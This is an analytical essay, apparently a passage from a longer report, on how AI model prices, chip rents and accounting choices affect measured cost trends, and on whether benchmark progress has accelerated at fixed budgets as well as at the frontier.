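*K*/*F* is the provider's cost per operation, which depends on its chips, its electricity and how busy the chips are. *P*/*K* is the markup. A tenfold fall in price looks the same on the chart whether the model needs a tenth of the computation, or the computation fell 2.5-fold while the cost per operation and the markup each halved.

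Outsiders can rarely observe *F* or *K* for a closed model, so they have to guess. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) guesses that OpenAI's gross margin is about 50% and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. A million output tokens cost $30 from GPT-5.5 and $4 from Kimi K2.6, a ratio of 7.5. If both guesses are right, serving those tokens costs OpenAI about $15 and Moonshot about $4, a ratio of less than four.

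The serving cost of a single model also varies with demand. At each step of generation, the chips read the model's parameters from memory, about 500 GB for Kimi K2.6, and one reading can serve hundreds of users. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, a rack of 72 chips produces about 109,000 tokens per second for 100 simultaneous users and 667,000 for 869 users. Filling the rack therefore cuts the cost per token about sixfold.

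Long inputs raise the cost. The table combines Epoch AI's more realistic estimates for Kimi K2.6 on 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips with two rental prices from The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. The rental price of one chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour within two months in early 2026.

| Tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Rent per million output tokens at $2.75 | At $4.08 |
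|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | $0.13 | $0.19 |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | $0.43 | $0.64 |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | $5.19 | $7.71 |

These rents include processing the input. They assume that the chips are always busy, so real costs would be higher. Between the shortest and longest requests, the input grows 16-fold but the rent grows 40-fold. With flat token prices, the customer's bill grows at most 16-fold, so a provider could make a profit on chat and a loss on long agent runs. The calculation treats each request as a single turn, so it leaves out caching, which would narrow the difference.

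### When the price changes but the model doesn't

A price change can alter which models dominate others even when the models themselves stay the same. oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese list of price changes, records that Google planned to double the token prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December 2026. On Arena's text chart in November, Carbon cost $0.05 per task and dominated Gemini 4 Neon, which cost $0.08. If Carbon's cost doubles to $0.10 and Neon's stays the same, Carbon will no longer dominate Neon.

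Google also planned to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. Claude Opus 4.6, which has nearly the same Arena rating, would then have a blended token price just over three times that of Gemini 3.8 Flash, down from almost seven times.

Investors can also keep prices low. The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026) quotes Kevin Simback of the start-up incubator Delphi Labs, who calls the years after ChatGPT's launch an era of "subsidised intelligence". In the extreme case, a model is free during a promotion, and its score costs nothing to obtain until the promotion ends. Gundlach and colleagues left free models out of their regressions for this reason.

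New chips lower the cost per operation, so a model's price can fall even if it needs as much computation as before. This is progress in hardware rather than in AI models. A frontier shift is better evidence of progress in models if those on the new frontier also use fewer tokens, or fewer parameters per token. Prices for open-weight models offer another check, because competition between hosts should keep them close to cost.

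### Token price against cost per task

Even the token price of a single model depends on who calculates it. Arena's blended price for Claude Fable 5 is $40 per million tokens. Zhu gets $20 by giving input three times the weight of output. Artificial Analysis gets $7.70 by assuming seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output. The $7.70 figure is the most realistic of the three for agents, because their input is mostly cached.

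A cut in the price per token can also overstate how much customers save. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reports that Anthropic charged a third as much per token for Opus 4.5 as for Opus 4.1, but that the new model used 60% more output tokens on the Intelligence Index.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $15 and $75 | $5 and $25 |
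| Output tokens | 30 million | 48 million |
| Cost of output | $2,250 | $1,200 |
| Other costs, mainly input | about $850 | about $300 |
| Total cost of the index | about $3,100 | about $1,500 |
| Index score | 59 | 70 |

The other costs correspond to 57 million input tokens for Opus 4.1 and 60 million for Opus 4.5. Spending on input therefore fell by nearly the full two-thirds price cut, while spending on output fell by less because Opus 4.5 generated more tokens. The total fell by about half. Opus 4.5 clearly dominates Opus 4.1, but this doesn't show that it needs less computation. Generating its longer answers would take less computation only if each token took at least 38% less than before, and Anthropic may instead have lowered the price by accepting a smaller margin.

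GPT-5.5, by contrast, has twice the token price of GPT-5.4, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that it used about 40% fewer tokens, so running the index cost only about 20% more (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

That comparison uses each model's highest effort setting, where GPT-5.5 scored 60 and GPT-5.4 scored 57. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 at that setting cost 30% less than the $4,800 for Claude Opus 4.7, or about $3,360, which implies about $2,800 for GPT-5.4. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.4's score of 57 for about $1,200, so an OpenAI customer could get the same score for less than half the cost, even though the price per token had doubled. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview already scored 57 for about $900, so GPT-5.5 extended the frontier to a higher score without lowering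 the cost of a score of 57.

Costs can also rise while token prices stay the same. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same list price as its predecessor but used 35–40% more tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026).

SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that cost per task determines what providers charge per token. If so, a provider can raise its token price when a new model needs fewer tokens, and customers receive only part of the saving. GPT-5.5 fits this explanation, but it may also be a larger model that needs more computation per token.

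### Which accounting choices bias a trend

Suppose a leaderboard's figure is *k* times what customers actually pay. If *k* is the same for every system and date, the whole frontier moves sideways on a logarithmic axis and the yearly rate of decline is unaffected. If *k* changes from *k*₁ to *k*₂, the change in log cost is wrong by

$$\ln\frac{k_2}{k_1}$$

List prices change at the same rate as what customers pay only if the percentage discount stays constant. Suppose the amount customers pay for a given score falls fivefold in a year, from $1 to $0.20. If they get half off the list price throughout, the list price also falls fivefold, from $2 to $0.40. If the discount starts during the year, the list price falls only 2.5-fold, from $1 to $0.40. Zhu notes that batch discounts and enterprise agreements can bring prices below list and that public records don't show them. The direction of the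 resulting bias is therefore unknown.

Subscriptions widen the gap between list price and what users actually pay. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription includes usage that could cost up to $14,000 at token prices. Only a subscriber who used the whole allowance would pay 1/70 of the list price, and that ratio changes whenever a company changes its usage limits.

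Caching can bias cost trends. Artificial Analysis began reporting cached input and its effect on cost in June 2026, so a series that combines costs from before and after that date could show a drop caused only by the change in accounting. If agents used caching more over time, a series that ignored it throughout would show costs falling too slowly.

The dollar figure for an open-weight model depends on which provider's price is used. Artificial Analysis uses either the developer's own price or the median across providers, while Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest. Suppose a model launches with one host at $1 per million tokens and later has five, at $0.50, $0.80, $1, $1.20 and $1.50. The median hasn't changed, but the lowest price has halved. Customers who can switch save money, though the typical host has become no more efficient.

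Prices for the same model can differ widely. In August, Willison gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731's prices as $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output. Under30CEO's *LLM API Pricing Climbs as Alibaba Lifts DeepSeek Rates* (2026) relays an October report from a price tracker that Alibaba had raised its prices for the model from $0.20 and $0.40 to $0.44 and $1.32. The report gives no effective date, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, Alibaba's new output price was almost five times Willison's August figure.

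Plotting old models at their current prices can hide much of a fall in cost. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% after its release. If a new model matches o3's score at a tenth of the original cost, the cost of that score has fallen tenfold since o3's launch, but a chart that plots o3 at its current price shows only a twofold fall. If a provider has raised an old model's price since launch, the chart exaggerates the fall. Zhu found that models' own prices fell by only about 7% a year on average, so the error is probably small for most models. It can still be large for a former record holder, which is often the starting point of these comparisons.

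Leaving out development costs mostly affects the figures for cheap models. If developing a model cost $100 million and customers used it for 10 billion tasks, development would add one cent per task, which is a third of the cost of a three-cent task but negligible for a three-dollar one. The omission also biases cost trends if developers spend more on training to make models cheaper to run. The price per task then falls faster than the full cost, unless the provider raises its markup to recover the training cost.

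### Scarce capacity in 2026

Chip rents rose in early 2026 because demand outgrew supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in rents for Nvidia's older H100 chips and links it to demand for Claude, open-weight models and computing power for newly funded AI companies. Google and Amazon Web Services also raised their cloud prices in January, and Alibaba Cloud followed in March, according to Index.vn's *2026 AI inflation erodes the era of cheap cloud* (2026). Tencent Cloud ended free trials of some language models and raised its prices for others.

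A leaderboard based on list prices would miss changes to usage limits and extra charges for business customers. The Decoder reports that the coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas, while Anthropic changed its session limits and temporarily offered double usage at quiet times. *Rising AI demand sees supplies dwindle and costs rise* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to charge some business customers for computing power on top of a flat fee, which could triple the bills of its heaviest users.

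The shortage may also affect the two ends of the frontier differently. Epoch AI estimated in May that the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough measures of demand were growing about tenfold. It expected the most capable models to become more expensive to use and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. If so, rising chip rents and markups would slow progress at a fixed budget more for expensive models than for cheap ones, even if both were improving equally fast.

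Higher rents can also hide technical progress. If rents rise by 40% and everything else stays the same, a model needs about 29% less computation per task to stay at the same price. That could be one reason Zhu's price index didn't fall between January and July 2026, though the index doesn't separate serving costs from markups.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) puts the November fall in the average token price at 39% and attributes it to sharper competition. But that average is weighted by use, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Suppose one model costs $10, another costs $1, and the cheaper one's share of tokens rises from 50% to 74%. The average price falls by 39% although neither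 provider has changed its price.

### Why use prices anyway

Dollar prices are the right measure of what a fixed budget buys, as long as they date from the day of the test and were available to the customer. A company with $10,000 to spend can run the same number of tasks whether a low price comes from a better algorithm or an investor's subsidy. Prices are also public, whereas the sizes and serving costs of closed models usually aren't. Token counts alone can't replace prices, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

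Researchers studying technical progress can use the token counts that Kapoor and colleagues wanted published to recalculate costs at constant prices. Opus 4.5 cost about half as much to run on the Intelligence Index as Opus 4.1, but at Opus 4.1's token prices it would have cost about $4,500, or 45% more. GPT-5.5 cost 20% more than GPT-5.4, but at GPT-5.4's token prices it would have cost about 40% less. These recalculated figures isolate the change in token use, but estimating the total computation would also require knowing how much computation each token took.

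## Whether scores are accelerating at every budget or only at the top

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Its *Methodology* explains that the index uses only benchmark scores, not the cost of achieving them. The finding therefore describes the top of the frontier. Testing for a speed-up at lower budgets requires cost data, and most of it begins too late to cover the 2024 change.

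### How Epoch AI found the speed-up

Epoch AI used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which only 17 scored higher than every earlier model. It fitted a straight line to those 17 record scores, then a line with one bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85.

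A bent line has more parameters than a straight one, so it can always fit the data at least as well. The researchers therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The bent line did better on both, and when they repeatedly resampled the data, it did better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. A speed-up is likely, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

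A gain of a few index points raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC-AGI, a year of progress would raise a score of 50% to 85% at the old pace and to 96% at the new one. On WeirdML, where scores rise more gradually with capability, it would raise a score of 50% to 66% at the old pace and to 77% at the new one.

The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. They could still be the cause. The fitted line has a bend but no jump, so if the record jumps and then climbs faster, the best-fitting bend comes before the jump.

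A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data from 1 September 2026, fits separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. When o1-mini was released, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the lines cross in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models were released.

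Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding with four measures of capability: the index itself, the time horizon from METR, an index of mathematics tests, and one based on WeirdML V2. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later scores.

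On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the analysis can't determine the exact growth rate. These three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

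WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so it is the closest of the four measures to a test with limited resources. But it limits attempts rather than dollars. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

The speed-up also seems to have happened once, rather than continuing. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

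### The record in November 2026

Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 173.4, with Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8, and Epoch AI, which calculates the scores, has listed the leader at 173. The better figure is therefore 173. The difference may only reflect an update, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results.

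Globaia's starting point of 122 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is a larger problem. In Epoch AI's September data, that version scores 126 and the June 2023 version scores 122. The rise since GPT-4 is therefore about 47 points, compared with 52 on Globaia's chart.

The trend since o1-mini reaches 168 in mid-November, so a score of 173 is about 5 points above it. That is still within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record at that date, about 165 to 174, so one such model isn't strong evidence of a second speed-up.

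METR has also found evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR used Anthropic's version of the index and found that the company's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but the ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The data also include models Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that the estimate is for an internal model, not the one Anthropic was launching. Nobody can buy an unreleased model, so these results can't show how scores changed at a given price.

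### Cheap models on the same index

Epoch AI's September data include many cheap models but list no prices. The table shows the scores available on 7 August each year for the best model overall, OpenAI's small models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.6 Luna) and DeepSeek's models.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 126.2 | 130.0 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 3.8, 20.0, 12.5 |
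| OpenAI's small models | 113.0 | 126.9 | 141.1 | 156.2 | 14.0, 14.2, 15.1 |
| DeepSeek's best model | — | 124.6 | 142.0 | 154.4 | 17.4, 12.4 |

The record score rose much faster in the year to August 2025, when reasoning models arrived, but OpenAI's small models improved at almost the same pace as before. They had already been catching up while the record barely moved. GPT-4 was such a large advance that no model passed it for nearly a year, and by August 2024 GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than the original GPT-4.

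This suggests that the 2024 speed-up was mainly at the top, but the comparison doesn't hold the budget fixed, because the small models had different prices and used different numbers of tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna may belong in a higher price class than GPT-5 nano. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 nano, which scored 146.3 in March 2026, would reduce the last gain from 15 points to 5. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 105 to 118.

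Whether the record seems to be speeding up or slowing down also depends on the month from which each year is measured, because the record rises in steps. From August to August, its yearly gain fell from 20.0 points to 12.5. From one 18 November to the next, starting in 2024, the gain rose from 16.4 points to 20.3, using a score of 173.4 for Fable 5.2. Fitting a line through all the records, as Epoch AI did, makes the result less dependent on that choice.

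### Progress at constant cost

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate better models from higher spending. They first fitted scores against time alone, then added the cost of running the benchmark:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\alpha+\beta_t\,t+\beta_c\ln(\text{cost})+\varepsilon$$

Here *s* is a model's score and *t* is time in years. When the equation includes cost, *β*ₜ is the yearly gain in logits between models that cost the same to run. The researchers used two main samples. The Pareto sample contains the same frontier models they used to estimate prices, and the record sample contains only models that set a new best score.

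| Benchmark and sample | Data points | Yearly gain in logits | Yearly gain at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Pareto | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond, record | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, Pareto | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, record | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Pareto | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified, record | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant roughly halves the yearly gain in the Pareto sample, from 1.30 logits to 0.68. Starting from a score of 50%, a year of progress leads to 66% at constant cost, compared with 79% without the adjustment. The rest of the progress accompanied higher spending. A tenfold increase in cost added 1.3 logits, as much as a year of unadjusted progress, and the coefficients imply that the models in this sample became about three times as expensive to run each year.

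Spending mattered much less on the other two benchmarks, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The coefficients from their Pareto samples imply that costs rose by only about a third each year. The researchers suggest that models improved on these tasks through reinforcement learning, which trains them on problems with checkable answers and doesn't directly make each answer cost more. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning also taught models to write much longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each answer.

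Gundlach and colleagues also report that the record on GPQA Diamond rose 48% faster than scores at constant cost, compared with 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on OTIS Mock AIME. These figures mix the two samples because they come from dividing the unadjusted gain of the record-setters by the adjusted gain of the Pareto models (1.00 divided by 0.68 for GPQA Diamond). Within the Pareto sample, the unadjusted gain is 91% higher than the adjusted one, while the two gains are the same within the record sample.

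The sample of record-setting models is weak evidence that spending doesn't matter, because it has only seven models and the researchers selected them by score alone. Too little data is probably also why higher spending seems to have lowered scores among the five record-setters on OTIS Mock AIME.

The researchers also tracked the best score under several spending caps. On GPQA Diamond, progress under the caps levelled off, while the record without a cap continued to rise. On the other two benchmarks, scores rose at a similar pace at every budget. On OTIS Mock AIME, for example, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the benchmark matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. That tenfold drop in cost was much faster than the average they estimated for this benchmark, which was about 12-fold a year.

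The data showing a levelling-off on GPQA Diamond stop in November 2025, and the levelling-off may have ended since. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna answered about 81% of the questions correctly at $0.0004 each, or about eight cents for all 198. That was the median cost among the models in Gundlach's Pareto sample, so a score this high no longer required a large budget.

Like the price regressions, these assume one constant rate, so they can't show acceleration. One of the paper's headings says that AI progress "slows" when inference prices are held constant, but this means that the estimated rate is lower, not that it falls over time. The data also begin in April 2024, the month when Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up, so they include nothing from the earlier, slower period.

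### The cost of setting a record

On the three benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They warn that the best systems could become available mainly to people and organisations with large budgets, and that research could slow as tests and training become more expensive.

A record in June 2026 fits this pattern. The Decoder reported that running the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 with Claude Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. But the next month, Opus 5 outscored Fable 5 and cost about a quarter less per task.

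The cost of a record has sometimes risen by much less than 3- to 18-fold a year, and sometimes it has fallen. On Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the top score rose from 70% to 97% in the year to September 2026, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $1.29. On ARC-AGI-1, the record's cost per task fell from $4,560 for the o3 preview to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro and then $0.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, the record's cost rose from about $180 per game in June 2026 to $475 in September.

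Costs can fall once a test becomes easy for the best models, because a developer can then match the record with a cheaper model. Costs are more likely to rise on a new test, where the best models still need as much reasoning as possible.

### Is the progress bought with inference spending?

Toby Ord argues that recent gains depend heavily on spending on inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his case and replies to it. Ord first argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Users pay for those longer outputs every time they run the model, whereas training is a one-time expense for the developer.

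He also argues that extra reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for extra inference. He compares two charts of scores on the AIME mathematics contest that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take two successive 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much.

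Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need longer outputs, but objects that Ord's evidence on costs comes only from models that were the best when they were released. The cost of reaching the same score soon falls. On FrontierMath, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell less than the token count did, by about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year.

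The reply also questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the computation axis, and they describe early models. Better training methods may have made reinforcement learning more effective since then. But Epoch AI accepts that costs could fall more slowly in future, because a model may need a minimum size to be a capable agent. It also accepts that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

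Both sides can be right, because Ord is describing the cost of a new capability and Epoch AI is describing what happens to that cost afterwards. Suppose the cost of a new record rises by a factor *R* each year, and the cost of matching any past record falls by a factor *F* each year. Someone with a fixed budget then moves through the past records at this fraction of the speed at which developers set new ones:

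$$\frac{\text{pace at a fixed budget}}{\text{pace of the record}}=\frac{\ln F}{\ln F+\ln R}$$

If new records cost the same every year, *R* is 1, and the record and the best score at a fixed budget improve at the same pace. If the cost of a record triples each year and the cost of matching a past record falls 5.3-fold, the pace at a fixed budget is 60% of the record's. With an 18-fold rise and an 11.7-fold fall, it is 46%. When record costs rise, scores at a fixed budget therefore improve more slowly than the record, but they keep improving as long as past records get cheaper.

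In this simple model, a speed-up at the top eventually reaches every budget. If a new record costs ten times what a user can spend and its cost falls 5.3-fold a year, the user waits about 17 months for it. A speed-up in September 2024 would reach that user in early 2026. Real costs fall less evenly, and usually fastest just after a model first reaches a score.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that cost per task can rise because models do larger tasks or because they spend more on the same task. Suppose an hour of someone's work costs $100, and a model does a one-hour task for $2. If a newer model does ten-hour tasks for $20 each, its cost per task is ten times higher but still 2% of the human cost. If it instead spends $20 on the same one-hour task to do it more reliably, its cost is 20% of the human cost and can rise only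 fivefold before a person becomes cheaper. Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second case.

According to the post, most progress in 2025 probably came from doing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost. Its charts illustrate this idea with invented data, so they aren't evidence either way. The post allows for exceptions, such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more computation relative to human cost. A commenter suggests comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double. If costs double faster, the inference cost per hour of human work replaced is rising.

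Fixed benchmarks help to separate the two causes because their tasks don't get larger. When a GPQA Diamond record costs more than the previous one, the extra money was spent on the same questions. Some of ARC Prize's records had little or no cost advantage over people. Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $13.62 per task on ARC-AGI-2, where a human panel cost $17, and GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $315 per game, against less than $18 for a human tester. Redwood Research's description may fit everyday software work better than puzzle records.

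### The three-date test at each budget

The table applies the three-date test to ARC Prize's verified scores and Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Each row gives the average monthly gain in each of the two periods.

| Benchmark and budget per task | Scores | Points a month | Logits a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, up to $1 | 60.8% (Jun 2025), 75% (Nov 2025), 98% (Feb 2026) | 2.8, then 7.7 | 0.13, then 0.93 |
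| ARC-AGI-1, up to $15 | 60.8% (Jun 2025), 90.5% (Dec 2025), 98% (Feb 2026) | 5.0, then 3.8 | 0.30, then 0.82 |
| ARC-AGI-2, up to $1 | 1.3% (Mar 2025), 6.5% (Jun 2025), 31% (Nov 2025) | 1.7, then 4.9 | 0.55, then 0.37 |
| ARC-AGI-2, up to $10 | 1.3% (Mar 2025), 8.6% (Jun 2025), 37.6% (Nov 2025) | 2.4, then 5.8 | 0.66, then 0.37 |
| ARC-AGI-2, any cost | 8.6% (Jun 2025), 54.2% (Dec 2025), 95.8% (Nov 2026) | 7.6, then 3.8 | 0.42, then 0.27 |
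| SWE-bench Verified, up to $0.05 | 60.8% (Dec 2025), 74.0% (Jun 2026), 93.0% (Sep 2026) | 2.2, then 6.3 | 0.10, then 0.51 |
| SWE-bench Verified, any cost | 76.4% (Dec 2025), 88.6% (Jun 2026), 97.0% (Sep 2026) | 2.0, then 2.8 | 0.15, then 0.48 |

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 at $1 per task sped up in both points and logits. Sampling error in the last score doesn't explain this. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's true score were 93%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the second gain would still be 6 points or 0.50 logits a month. Familiarity with the puzzles might explain part of the speedup, since ARC Prize suspected that developers had trained on a lot of ARC data by then.

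At a budget of $10 per task, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in November 2025, with 80% at about $1.50 per task. Progress at that budget still sped up on both scales, but this isn't fully independent of the $1 result, because the first and last scores are the same at both budgets. Raising the limit to $15 adds GPT-5.2 Pro, and progress then speeds up on only one of the two scales. At ten cents, there are scores for only two dates, which is too few to test for acceleration.

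The highest score regardless of cost jumped from 43% to 87.5% in the second half of 2024, rose by only 3 points in 2025, and then reached 98% in two months. Most of the progress on this benchmark in 2025 was therefore at lower budgets, where models were approaching a score that the o3 preview had already reached at enormous cost.

**ARC-AGI-2.** At both the $1 and $10 budgets, progress in 2025 sped up in points but slowed in logits. The logit result is especially weak because the starting score of 1.3% is only one or two tasks out of 120. Neither budget has a comparable score with a published cost from later in 2026. The record score rose more slowly on both scales after December 2025, though by November 2026 it was close to the ceiling.

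On ARC-AGI-3, only the top of the frontier has enough dated scores to show a trend. With the Standard harness, the record rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September, and Mowshowitz reports 79% for Fable 5.2 in November. The monthly gain fell from about 27 points to 8, or from 1.5 logits to 0.4. Some cheap models were far behind; Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%. The large gains of 2026 on this test came mainly from expensive systems, but the test is so hard that improvement in weaker models might hardly show.

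On SWE-bench Verified, the best score at a five-cent budget and the record score both rose at an accelerating rate on both scales, and the five-cent score gained more in the last period. This is the clearest evidence of acceleration at a very low budget, though it is less convincing because the fixes are public and some tasks are flawed.

Other leaderboards have too few comparable dates to show whether scores are accelerating. The Intelligence Index changed its tests too often, except during a period of about six weeks in the summer of 2026. On Arena's agent chart, the score gap between the best agent and the cheapest ones widened between August and October 2026, but those are the only two comparable dates.

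All the series in the table start in 2025, so they can't show whether Epoch AI's 2024 speed-up also happened at fixed budgets. A direct test would fit a bent line to the best score at each budget:

$$\ln\frac{S(b,t)}{1-S(b,t)}=\alpha_b+\beta_b\,t+\gamma_b\max(0,\,t-t_0)+\varepsilon$$

Here *S*(*b*, *t*) is the best score at budget *b* on date *t*, and *t*₀ is the date of the bend. Progress has sped up at the budgets where *γ* is positive, which could be all of them or only the highest. Neither Epoch AI's trend analyses nor Gundlach's regressions estimate *γ* by budget. Emberson and Roodman's cost data would be a good starting point because they begin in 2023 and cover many budgets, with several effort settings for the same model.
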